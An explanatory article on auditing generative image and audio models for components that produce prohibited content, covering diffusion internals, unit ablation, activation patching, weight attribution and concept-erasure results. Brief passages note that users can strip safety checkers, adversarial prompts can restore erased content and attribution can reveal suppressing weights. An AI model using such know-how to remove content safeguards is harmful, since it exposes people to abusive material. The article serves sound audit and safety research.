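# Auditing generative image and audio models for internal components that produce prohibited content

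## What is being audited, and why look inside the model?

Generative image and audio models are neural networks that produce pictures, speech or music, usually from a written description. Some are available only through a company's online service. Others are open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run, alter and share a copy. An audit checks whether a model can produce prohibited content, meaning output that a law or a platform's rules forbid. An auditor who has the parameters can also look for the parts of the network that produce this content.

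The main kinds of prohibited image content are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), intimate imagery of real people made without their consent, sexual or violent material on platforms that ban it, and near-exact copies of protected works. In audio, they are voices cloned without the speaker's permission and near-exact copies of protected songs and recordings. Researchers define "not safe for work" (NSFW) content differently. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as anything that "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety", and tests nudity, violence and horror. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, Boston University and the child-protection organisation Thorn, uses the term only for adult sexual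 content and treats CSAM as a separate category. Much of what either paper calls NSFW is lawful in many countries, so results about NSFW content may not hold for illegal content.

### How a text-to-image model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a convenient example. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe it as the image model that interpretability researchers have studied most. It is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021).

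The prompt first goes to a text encoder, a network that turns each piece of the text into a vector (a list of numbers). Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses an encoder called CLIP, which learned to match captions with images and produces vectors of 768 numbers. The larger SDXL joins the outputs of two encoders into vectors of 2,048 numbers, as Shirvani reports in *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field.

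The picture starts as random noise. Working on pixels would be slow, so the model works on a latent, which is a smaller grid of numbers. A separately trained autoencoder compresses images into latents and can expand latents back into images. In one configuration that Shirvani gives, a 256 by 256 pixel image with three colour values per pixel becomes a 32 by 32 grid with four values per position, which is 48 times fewer numbers.

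A network called the denoiser then does most of the work. During training, developers take the latent z₀ of a real image and mix it with random noise ε:

z_t = √a_t · z₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here t is the step, and a_t shrinks as t grows, so z_t is almost pure noise when t is large. The denoiser receives z_t, the step number and the encoded caption, and training adjusts its parameters to make its estimate of the added noise ε as accurate as possible. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it, removes a part, and repeats. Rombach and colleagues cite 25 to 1,000 such steps for earlier diffusion models, and later sampling methods need fewer. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

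The prompt influences this process through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. Each position in the latent has a query vector Q, and each piece of the prompt has a key vector K and a value vector V. The layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. For each position, the layer compares the query with all the keys, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. A position where a dog is taking shape can therefore put most of its weight on the word "dog".

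Most systems strengthen the prompt's effect further with classifier-free guidance. At each step the denoiser makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines them as (1 + w) · ε(prompt) − w · ε(empty). At w = 0 this equals the estimate with the prompt, and a larger w pushes the picture harder towards the prompt.

Two of these details matter for an audit. First, the denoiser reuses the same parameters at every step, so while generating one picture, a single neuron has a separate activation for each step, each position in the latent, and usually each of the two guidance estimates. Second, a developer or user can change what the model draws by altering the text encoder without changing the denoiser. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that they had to take measurements from the text encoder as well to detect such changes in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

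The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net with 860 million parameters, a network that shrinks the latent grid in stages and then enlarges it again. Newer models have moved to diffusion transformers, which cut the latent into patches and process them as a sequence. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) places Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image in this group. Stable Diffusion 3 introduced joint attention, in which text and image vectors pass through the same attention operation. It therefore lacks the separate cross-attention layers where an auditor would look for the prompt's influence in a U-Net. Many recent systems also train with rectified flow or flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself, and these systems often need fewer steps to generate an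 image. A smaller family of models generates images without denoising, producing a sequence of discrete symbols one at a time.

### How audio models differ

A waveform holds tens of thousands of samples for every second of sound, so nearly all audio systems also generate a compressed description, whose kind varies by system, and leave the rest to a decoder. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) gives figures for MusicGen, an open text-to-music model. Its codec, the network that encodes and decodes the sound, divides the audio into 50 frames a second and describes each frame with four symbols, called tokens, from tables of 2,048 entries. The first token gives a rough version of the frame, and the other three correct the remaining error. That makes 200 tokens a second, or 6,000 for a 30-second clip. A transformer predicts them in sequence,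 much as a language model predicts text. MusicGen staggers the four streams of tokens so that each step can produce one token from every stream, and the clip therefore takes about 1,500 steps.

Other music systems denoise a continuous latent, as Stable Diffusion does, and then use a decoder to turn it into audio. In hybrid systems, a language model generates tokens that outline the piece, and a diffusion or flow model turns them into sound.

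What an activation refers to depends on whether the model generates music by tokens or by diffusion. Each step of a token model corresponds to a moment in the music, so an auditor can look up which neurons were active while the model was producing a particular bar. Each step of a diffusion model revises the whole excerpt, so the step number indicates how far denoising has progressed, while position in the latent corresponds to time in the recording.

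Audio models also take inputs other than a text description. The music model in *ACE-Step* (2025) has separate encoders for the text prompt, the lyrics and the singer's voice. The voice encoder condenses ten seconds of unaccompanied singing into a vector of 512 numbers. The developers withheld this vector half the time during the main training phase so that the model would produce a reasonable vocal timbre without it. ACE-Step 1.5, a later version studied in *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), likewise feeds the caption, lyrics and optional reference audio into a diffusion transformer through cross-attention.

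The reference recording matters most in speech. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) defines zero-shot voice cloning as generating speech in a target speaker's voice from a short recording, with no further training. CosyVoice 3.0, one of the two systems in that paper, first generates speech tokens from the text one by one. A flow-matching network then turns them into a spectrogram (a map of loudness by pitch and time), using the recording's tokens, its spectrogram and a vector that represents the speaker. A final network converts the new spectrogram into a waveform. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes a speaker encoder that condenses a recording of any length into one fixed-size vector and needs no transcript.

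Voice-cloning systems of this kind take the voice to be copied as part of their input. Their parameters hold a general ability to imitate, which works the same way for an actor who has licensed her voice as for a person who never agreed. An auditor may find where the network carries information about speaker identity, but no component carries information about consent, because consent depends on facts outside the network.

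### The parts an auditor can name

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Any separable part of a model, from one weight to a whole layer | A single weight in the denoiser |
| Layer | One stage of the network, which takes in vectors and passes on new ones | A cross-attention layer in the U-Net |
| Unit | A single neuron or channel whose activation an auditor can read and change | One channel in the U-Net's middle block |
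| Activation | The number or vector that a component outputs while the model runs | The value 0.7 at step 12, near the upper left of the latent |
| Feature | One direction in activation space, learned by a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few such directions) | A direction along which activations grow when the picture contains a dog |
| Linear probe | A simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they carry some information | A classifier that reads a music model's activations and predicts whether anyone is singing |
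| LoRA adaptor | A small file of low-rank weight changes that specialises a base model | A file that makes Stable Diffusion 1.5 paint in watercolour |

Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while activations depend on the input. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) make this distinction in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* to separate their work on weights from earlier studies of activations. An auditor can read the weights from the model file, but has to run at least part of the model on some input to obtain an activation.

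A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adaptor has a small file because it stores two thin matrices, B and A, instead of a new version of a weight matrix W. The adapted model uses W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while B and A with a rank of 32 together hold 64,000. Users exchange adaptor files and combine them with a base model they already have, so Suriyakumar and colleagues screen the adaptor rather than the complete model.

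### What output testing can and cannot show

The direct way to learn what a model produces is to run it. A tester assembles prompts, generates images or sound, and has people or an automatic classifier label the results. One correctly labelled example of prohibited content shows that the model can produce it, but a test that finds none is much less conclusive. If 3,000 independent generations contain no prohibited content, the true rate on that mix of prompts could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence, and the test puts no limit on the rate for other prompts.

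The right prompts to try are not obvious either. Chen and colleagues generated 8,015 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from four prompt collections, had three experts label each image, and scored the wording of the prompts for toxicity. The most toxic collection, 500 prompts from the forum 4chan, produced the smallest share of unsafe images, 23.1 per cent. A collection with much milder wording produced 75.8 per cent, though it had only 30 prompts, so the exact gap is unreliable. Part of the reason for the difference is that many of the 4chan prompts were opinions that described little to depict. A tester who picked prompts by how offensive they sound would still have favoured the collection that produced the smallest share of unsafe images.

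The labels add their own errors. NudeNet, one of the classifiers that Chen and colleagues compared, detects exposed body parts, so it cannot detect violence or horror. Other classifiers were stricter or more lenient than the human annotators, and abstract or artistic images caused further disagreement.

Testers also have to repeat the prompting and review for every modified model, and hosting platforms receive far more adaptors than anyone could test this way. Reviewing prohibited material also places a psychological burden on the reviewers. For CSAM, testers cannot lawfully use this method in the United States and several other jurisdictions, where, as Suriyakumar and colleagues point out, even attempting to generate the material is illegal.

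Output tests also treat the whole system as one unit. Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes with a safety checker that turns explicit images black. A test of the complete system would record a black image as safe, even though the denoiser had produced explicit content. This matters a great deal for open-weight models because users can remove the checker.

### Three questions that need different evidence

An auditor may want to know whether a model can produce prohibited content, which components cause it to do so, or whether a claimed removal of that ability is real. A method that answers one of these questions may not help with the others, though they are easy to confuse because all three concern the same model and content.

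The screening method of Suriyakumar and colleagues provides evidence about whether a model can produce prohibited content. They feed random noise to a model with an adaptor attached, record activations inside the denoiser, and train a classifier on the recordings, without decoding an image. The classifier predicts only whether someone trained the adaptor directly on material from the forbidden category, which is narrower than whether the model can produce such material. This definition excludes merged models and combinations of adaptors. A positive result also does not identify the weights responsible.

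Nguyen and colleagues estimate how much each weight contributes to a concept, such as an object or a style, by approximating the effect of setting that weight to zero. Their procedure for erasing a concept begins by generating images of it, so nobody could lawfully apply it to CSAM in that form. They also cite a finding by Hase and colleagues that, in language models, editing layers that causal analysis had not singled out could also change stored facts. They conclude that causal analysis and model editing may answer different questions. An auditor who correctly identifies the components behind an output may therefore still not know where a repair will work, and a successful repair at some layer does not prove that the content came from there.

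Claims of removal usually rest on output tests. Chen and colleagues compare 13 removal methods partly by their erasure proportion, (N_original − N)/N_original, where N_original and N are the numbers of images from the original and edited models that a classifier assigns to the unwanted theme. If the original model yields 200 such images and the edited one 10, the proportion is 0.95. Like any output test, this one depends on the chosen prompts and classifier. Nguyen and colleagues list several studies in which adversarial prompts brought back supposedly erased content.

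The score also doesn't show whether the method changed the model itself. Some of the methods in the comparison retrain the U-Net or the text encoder. Others leave the weights unchanged and only steer the noise estimates away from the unwanted theme during generation, so the content returns if a user runs the same weights without the steering. Two models could therefore score 0.95 on the same test even though one of them still has all the components that produced the content.

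## How do experiments show that a unit causes an output?

To show that a component produces certain content, a researcher changes it while the model runs and measures the effect on the output. For image generators, this approach goes back to *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). *GAN Dissection* studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of model that turns a vector of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. A GAN has no denoising steps, so each unit has only one activation per position in each image.

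Each generator had learned to imitate photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. Most experiments used a layer with 512 units, each with an 8 by 8 grid of activations covering the image.

### Matching units to objects

The first step, which Bau and colleagues call dissection, looks for units that are active wherever a certain object appears. The researchers enlarge a unit's grid to the size of the image and mark the pixels where the activation exceeds a threshold. A segmentation model, a separate network that labels each pixel with the object it shows, marks the pixels that show a tree, for example. The agreement between the two marked areas is their intersection over union (IoU):

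IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one area

Suppose the unit's area covers 300 pixels, the tree covers 400, and 200 pixels lie in both. Together the areas cover 500 pixels, so the IoU is 200/500, or 0.4. Bau and colleagues add up the areas over many images before dividing. They choose each threshold using a separate set of images, so that the unit's area gives as much information as possible about where the object is. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many colours and shapes, seen from many viewpoints, with an IoU of 0.34 over 1,000 images.

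The result depends on which objects the segmentation model can label. Human annotators agreed on a word for 201 of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of those, and raters accepted 149 of the labels. The method could not label one unit that was active on white bars at the top and bottom of the image, because the segmentation model had no category for them. An auditor would have the same difficulty with any prohibited category that the detector does not recognise.

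A high IoU shows that the unit and the object occur together, but the same earlier computation could cause both, without the unit contributing anything to the object. Training a linear probe does not solve this problem. Bau and colleagues point out that a layer's activations contain everything the later layers need to draw the picture, so they must contain information about every visible object. Finding this information with a probe does not show which units the later layers use to draw the object.

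A unit can also be inactive while the model draws the object it is associated with. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes one such unit in a model that generates pictures of kitchens. The unit's highest activation predicted with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. The model sometimes drew windows while this unit was inactive, which suggests that other units can draw them too. An auditor who monitored only this unit would miss those pictures.

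### Switching units off and on

The second step is intervention. To ablate a set of units, Bau and colleagues set their activations to zero and let the later layers finish the picture. To insert the units, they set the activations to a high value, the average that each unit has where the object is present. The segmentation model then measures how much of the object appears in each version. The average causal effect of a set of units U on an object c is

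δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

Here x_i is the image with the units inserted, x_a is the image with them ablated, s_c is 1 where the segmentation model finds the object and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over images and locations.

In an invented example, trees appear at 20 per cent of locations in unmodified images, at 50 per cent with the units inserted and at 5 per cent with them ablated. The average causal effect is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. Bau and colleagues also divide an object's effect by its rate in unmodified images, here 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25, so that they can compare common objects with rare ones.

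An auditor should look at the effects of insertion and ablation separately. In this example, insertion added 30 percentage points of trees and ablation removed 15. Insertion shows that the units can make the model draw trees, while ablation shows how much the model relies on them when it draws trees on its own. A set of units could have a large average causal effect almost entirely because of insertion, in which case removing the units would do little to stop the prohibited content.

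### Why the researchers ranked sets of units

Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they needed to find the best set of units. They could not test every set because there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Testing units one at a time would be fast, but it would miss units that matter only in combination.

The researchers gave each unit a coefficient α between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly the intervention acts on it. At α = 0.3, ablation reduces the unit's activation by 30 per cent, and insertion moves it 30 per cent of the way to the high value. The coefficients started in proportion to each unit's IoU. An optimiser then adjusted all 512 together to increase the average causal effect, with a penalty on large coefficients that favoured a small set of units. Finally, the researchers ranked the units by coefficient and usually kept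 the top 20.

In a generator of church scenes, ablating more tree units removed more trees and left the buildings in place. The 2018 paper plots this as a curve and gives no percentage. In 2020, Bau and colleagues reported that ablating 20 tree units cut tree pixels by 53.3 per cent over 10,000 images. They had chosen those 20 by IoU, so the figure does not measure how well the optimised ranking works. Where trees disappeared, the generator filled in the walls and windows behind them.

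In conference rooms, ablating 20 units erased most people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as chairs in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator is barely able to leave out objects that nearly every training image contains. In some scenes, paintings or other similar-looking objects replaced the windows. A window detector would count this as a removal, so an auditor also has to look at what appears instead.

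In the same study, the researchers identified 20 units that caused visual flaws and ablated them. This improved the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. As a control, they ablated 20 random units, which left the distance almost unchanged at 43.17. The improvement therefore depended on which units were removed.

### Swapping parts of two pictures

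In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) generated two pictures and recorded the activations for each at one layer. They then replaced the first picture's activations in a chosen group of channels with the second picture's, rather than with zeros or fixed high values, and ran the later layers on the result to produce a hybrid picture.

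To measure the influence of a group of channels, the researchers compared many hybrids with the originals pixel by pixel and averaged the absolute differences. A swap may brighten a pixel in one pair of pictures and darken it in another, and without absolute values the two effects would cancel out. The resulting influence map shows where in the picture the channels have an effect.

The researchers then grouped channels with similar maps, without using object labels. In a model of celebrity faces, this produced three groups, which mainly affected the background, the face and the hair. When the researchers repeated the grouping on overlapping parts of the data, more than 90 per cent of the assignments agreed, but agreement dropped considerably with four groups. Swapping the face group between two images gave the first person the second person's facial features but kept the first person's hair.

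This method needs no detector, so it could also find components for content that no segmentation model can label. However, an influence map shows only where the picture changes, and someone still has to look at the hybrids to see what changed. In a larger face model, swaps had a noticeable effect only when the researchers changed channels in two successive layers, so testing one layer at a time would have missed these groups of channels.

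### Activation patching in a diffusion model

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, the source run, and records an activation. The researcher then runs the model on a different prompt, the target run, usually from the same starting noise, and replaces the corresponding activation with the recorded one, leaving the rest of the model to run as normal. If the output moves towards that of the source run, the copied activation carries information that later layers use. In a diffusion model, the researcher usually repeats the copy at each denoising step.

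A common score, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives for language models, compares the patched run with the two original runs:

score = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Suppose a classifier finds a dog in 90 per cent of source images, 10 per cent of target images and 70 per cent of patched images. The score is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, so the copied activation accounts for three-quarters of the difference.

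*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a patching experiment on an image-recognition network that counts objects. The researchers ran the network on a picture with two objects, took a middle-layer activation at the position of one of them, and copied it into a run on a picture with one object. The predicted count changed from one to two, which showed that the network used the information in the activation. A probe could have shown only that the activation held information about the count.

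### Which layers decide what a sign says?

In Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, the researchers used patching to find the layers that determine written text in a picture. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the word to appear, for instance on a sign. They ran the model on the prompt with the new word and stored the keys and values that each attention layer computed from the text. Then they copied these, one layer at a time, into a run with the original word. Text-recognition software measured how well the lettering in the picture matched the new word. (The paper uses "source" and "target" the other way round, because its authors think of the task as editing the first picture.)

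In SDXL, every cross-attention layer receives the same encoded prompt, so a researcher can simply give one layer a different prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 changes the text vectors from layer to layer, and a researcher has to copy them from a real run. The researchers found few layers that changed the word in any of the three models:

| Model | Attention layers tested | Layers that changed the word | Share of the model's parameters |
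|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 70 | 3 | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 22 | 1 | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 24 | 1 | 0.23% |

They then checked whether these layers affected anything else. They gave the three SDXL layers a prompt with a different word and background, while the other layers kept the original prompt. The match with the new word rose from 0.206 to 0.331, and the match with the original word fell from 0.354 to 0.203, on a scale where 1 is perfect. SDXL spells poorly, so even the original word scored low before patching. The background stayed closer to the original prompt (0.724 similarity) than to the new one (0.440).

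Experiments by Staniszewski and colleagues support the claim that layers containing less than 1 per cent of the model's parameters are enough to change which word appears in an image. The researchers conclude more broadly that these parameters are responsible for text in images. But the rest of the network still has to draw the letters, and patching one layer does not show which parts make that possible.

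Another test of the method used offensive words, which many platforms' rules forbid. For each of 400 prompts containing such a word, the selected layers received a harmless word in its place. In SDXL, the average toxicity score of the text in the pictures was 0.003, compared with 0.222 for Safe Diffusion, an existing filter that steers generation. Giving the harmless word to the whole model brought the score to zero but changed the rest of the picture more. Neither replacement changes the model's weights.

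### Taking information away from a diffusion transformer

Zarei, Basu and colleagues tested whether withholding information removes content in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025). The study covers three diffusion transformers (PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA) and six kinds of content, including copyrighted characters, celebrities, artistic styles, and a safety category with nudity and gore.

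The method first ranks the model's blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up a transformer, by how much a word such as "Batman" adds to the image vectors in each block. To measure this, it multiplies the word's value vector by its attention weight and the output matrix, sums over the attention heads, and takes the length of the result. It then averages this length over image positions, prompts and random seeds. A large contribution does not prove that the block matters for the final picture, since later layers might not use it or might cancel it.

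They therefore tested the ranking by giving the top blocks a neutral prompt, with "a character" in place of "the Batman", and the other blocks the original prompt. In PixArt-α, changing the prompt in four blocks was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80 per cent of the artists. Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12. In FLUX, the intervention removed copyrighted characters, celebrities and famous places much more effectively than animals. Earlier studies of U-Nets had also found some content in a few layers and some spread over more.

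The number of blocks an auditor has to examine therefore depends on the model and the content. An auditor may need to examine twelve blocks for one painter and four for another, so a result for artistic style in general would be a poor guide to either. For a prohibited category, an average over many concepts could hide the few that need far more blocks.

Staniszewski and colleagues add a new word and find layers that are sufficient to change the text, while Zarei and colleagues remove information and find blocks that the model needs to produce the content. An auditor who wants to disable a component needs evidence of the kind Zarei and colleagues provide. Researchers have since applied patching to music models.

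### Content that the prompt does not mention

All these diffusion experiments change the prompt, so they can only find components through which the prompt acts. A model also fills in details that the prompt leaves open, and some of those details could be prohibited.

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, studied details that the prompt leaves open, using prompts such as "a photo of a person". They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, used a classifier to label each person's apparent gender, age and race, and trained linear probes to predict the labels from each layer's activations. The probes were generally more accurate after self-attention layers, which exchange information between positions in the image, than after cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. A search limited to cross-attention could therefore have missed the most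 informative layers.

Because probes show only correlation, the researchers also shifted activations along the direction that the probe had learned, in two to four of the best self-attention layers. For gender, the distance between the proportions in the generated images and a reference distribution fell from 0.564 to 0.087. If the reference is an even split, this corresponds to a change from about 90:10 to 56:44. Image quality hardly changed. The layers clearly affect gender in the images, but shifting their activations does not prove that the model normally determines gender there.

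### How the replacement value changes the ranking

Every intervention replaces a unit's original activation with another value, commonly zero, the unit's average, or its value in another run. The choice of value can change which unit appears to have the larger effect. In an invented example, a classifier scores pictures for containing a tree. Unit A has an activation of 5 in every picture, and each one-point drop lowers the score by 0.1. Unit B has an activation of 2 in pictures with trees and 0 in pictures without, and each one-point drop lowers the score by 0.2. Half of the pictures contain trees, so B's average is 1. In a picture with a tree, setting A to zero lowers the score by 0.5 and setting B to zero lowers it by 0.4, but setting A to its average leaves the score unchanged and setting B to its average lowers it by 0.2.

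| Replacement value | Drop in score for unit A | Drop in score for unit B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| The unit's average | 0 | 0.2 | B |
| Value from a picture without trees | 0 | 0.4 | B |

Unit A ranks first with zero ablation even though its activation never depends on trees. The whole picture may depend on A, so switching it off would damage trees along with everything else. An auditor could mistake a unit like this for the source of any prohibited content they tested. A is also never zero in normal use. Besserve and colleagues warn that unusual values can produce artefacts, so they took their replacement values from another real run. Even then, the model may never produce that combination of activations from two runs by itself.

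Ablating units can also damage the rest of the picture. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, in a GAN that generated images of churches, ablating more units made a stain smaller but made the trees and the church worse. An auditor should therefore measure how ablation affects unrelated content as well as the content of interest.

When an experiment copies a unit's value from one run to another, the result also depends on the direction of the copy. Suppose that a model draws an object only when units A and B both have the values they take in a run that produces the object. Replacing A's value in that run with one from a run without the object removes the object, so A appears essential. If the experiment instead copies only A's value into the run without the object, nothing changes because B still has its original value, and A appears irrelevant.

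*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this matters in language models. It ranked attention heads in both directions and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. On a task where GPT-2 small must pick the right one of two names, the correlation was 0.919 when the second prompt only swapped the names. It was 0.509 when the second prompt differed more, and it fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. These figures may not hold for image models, but they are a reason to use prompt pairs that differ as little as possible, like those of Staniszewski and colleagues.

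The combined effect of several components may also differ from the sum of their individual scores. In GPT-2 small, replacing all 144 attention heads reduced performance on the names task less than replacing only the 26 heads that earlier research had linked to it. *GAN Dissection* partly avoids this problem by optimising the coefficients of all units together. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces pathways of several learned features in diffusion transformers, tests them by intervention, and reports effects that changing one feature at a time did not achieve.

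## How are millions of weights ranked without testing each one?

Researchers could patch SDXL's 70 attention layers one at a time, but there are far too many individual weights to test this way. At one picture per second, it would take about 27 years to set each of the 860 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net to zero in turn and generate a single picture each time. Researchers therefore calculate an attribution score for every weight, which estimates how much the weight contributes to a chosen output. They then ablate only the weights with the highest scores and check whether the content disappears.

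### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

One way to obtain scores is to switch off many components at once, at random, and work out afterwards which ones mattered. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, did this for image classifiers. They ablated a random 5 or 10 per cent of a network's components, recorded how strongly the network still favoured the correct label for a given picture, and repeated this with a new random set. Then they fitted a linear model to the results:

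output ≈ b + α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α_N m_N

Here m_i is 1 if component i is intact and 0 if it is ablated, b is a constant, and α_i is the component's estimated contribution. Estimating these contributions is like working out the price of each item in a shop from the totals on many receipts.

The linear form gives each component a fixed contribution no matter which others are missing. This is a simplification, because components in a real network interact. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the fitted model predicted the effects of new random ablations well.

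However, the method needs many ablation runs. For each picture, the researchers used 50,000 runs for a network with 2,306 components, 100,000 for one with 22,720 and 200,000 for one with 82,944. These components were whole filters or rows of weight matrices, not single weights. The largest network needed about 2.4 runs per component. At that rate, scoring every weight in the Stable Diffusion U-Net would take about two billion runs for each concept.

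### From the linear model to weight times gradient

Nguyen and colleagues keep the linear model but avoid the random ablations. Their method is called Component Attribution for Diffusion Model (CAD). It starts from an objective J, a number that measures how strongly a model with weights w generates a concept. In the linear model, setting a group of weights S to zero lowers J by the sum of their contributions:

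J(original) − J(ablated) ≈ sum of α_i over the weights in S

The gradient ∂J/∂w_i gives the rate at which J changes when weight w_i changes slightly. A first-order Taylor expansion assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to the new value. Setting w_i to zero changes it by −w_i, so the expansion predicts that J will change by −w_i · ∂J/∂w_i. For the whole group, the predicted fall is

J(original) − J(ablated) ≈ sum of w_i · ∂J/∂w_i over the weights in S

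Comparing the two sums gives the score:

α_i ≈ w_i · ∂J/∂w_i

Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, calculates the gradients for all the weights in one backward pass. CAD took about 66 seconds on a single graphics card to score and edit Stable Diffusion 1.4 for one object.

An invented example with three weights shows how the ranking works. Suppose J is 1.0 in the original model.

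| Weight | Value | Gradient | Score | Predicted J with this weight at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1.3 |

A is the largest weight, but B ranks first because J is much more sensitive to it. C's negative score predicts that J would rise if C were removed. Some components do suppress a concept, so someone could misuse a ranking to find and remove them.

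The shortcut loses some accuracy. Shah and colleagues tried the same product of parameter and gradient on their classifiers, and the fitted linear model predicted the effects of ablation better in every comparison. But they zeroed whole filters and rows. Zeroing a single weight is a smaller change, so the loss of accuracy may be smaller.

### Removing the weights that rank highest

Nguyen and colleagues first tested the approximation. They set small random groups of weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to zero, 1,000 times, and compared the actual change in J with the sum of the weights' scores. They describe the correlation as good. This check does not cover the most important case, because an auditor would remove the highest-scoring weights instead of random ones.

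The next test used pictures. For each of ten kinds of object, the researchers removed the top 0.1 per cent of the components they had scored. They generated 500 images of each kind and labelled them with a separate image classifier. The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier recognised the requested object.

| Object removed | That object, before | That object, after | Other nine objects, before | Other nine objects, after |
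|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2 | 0.4 | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| Chain saw | 69.0 | 0.0 | 79.2 | 69.2 |
| Church | 76.2 | 1.6 | 78.4 | 73.5 |
| English Springer (a dog) | 93.8 | 1.4 | 76.4 | 71.9 |
| French horn | 98.6 | 4.4 | 75.9 | 70.9 |
| Garbage truck | 85.6 | 3.8 | 77.4 | 63.7 |
| Gas pump | 79.0 | 0.2 | 78.1 | 67.7 |
| Golf ball | 95.8 | 4.2 | 76.2 | 73.3 |
| Parachute | 96.2 | 2.0 | 76.2 | 68.9 |
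| Tench (a fish) | 80.4 | 0.2 | 77.9 | 72.7 |

The other nine objects act as a control, because their figures would also have collapsed if the edit had simply broken the model. Those figures fell by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from about 3 for the golf ball to almost 14 for the garbage truck. Nguyen and colleagues tested the hypothesis that removing a few components stops the model from generating a concept and leaves other concepts unaffected. Their results support the claim about removal much better than the claim that other concepts are unaffected. They accept that some of the removed weights probably serve several concepts, and they saw the same overlap in painting styles, where removing Rembrandt's style could affect Caravaggio's.

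The result also depends on where the researchers look. The figures above come from the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the latent separately. The researchers repeated the test in other parts of the U-Net, and these are the averages over the ten objects:

| Part of the U-Net | Removed object recognised (%) | Other objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.2 | 78.2 |
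| Feed-forward layers | 1.8 | 71.2 |
| Self-attention layers | 5.3 | 58.0 |
| Cross-attention layers | 25.4 | 42.3 |
| Residual connections | 19.0 | 20.9 |

In the residual connections, removing the top-ranked weights for one object damaged all the others nearly as much. Cross-attention gave a poor result even though patching a few cross-attention layers was enough to change the word on a sign in SDXL. Patching doesn't change a layer's weights, whereas zeroing them can easily harm unrelated pictures because every prompt uses them.

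### Explicit content and newer models

For explicit content, Nguyen and colleagues used 4,702 prompts from I2P, a public collection designed to test for inappropriate images. The nudity detector NudeNet assigned 798 labels for exposed body parts to the original model's pictures and 43 after the edit, which removed less than 0.1 per cent of the scored weights. One picture can have several labels. The fall was uneven, which the total does not show. Labels for female breasts dropped from 271 to 6, but those for male genitalia only from 18 to 13.

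For pictures generated from 30,000 everyday captions, the match between picture and caption hardly changed, and the Fréchet Inception Distance improved from 14.1 to 12.4.

The method worked less well on the other models they tried:

| Model | Nudity labels before | Nudity labels after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 798 | 43 | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 748 | 95 | 87.3% |
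| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 514 | 157 | 69.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 761 | 277 | 63.6% |

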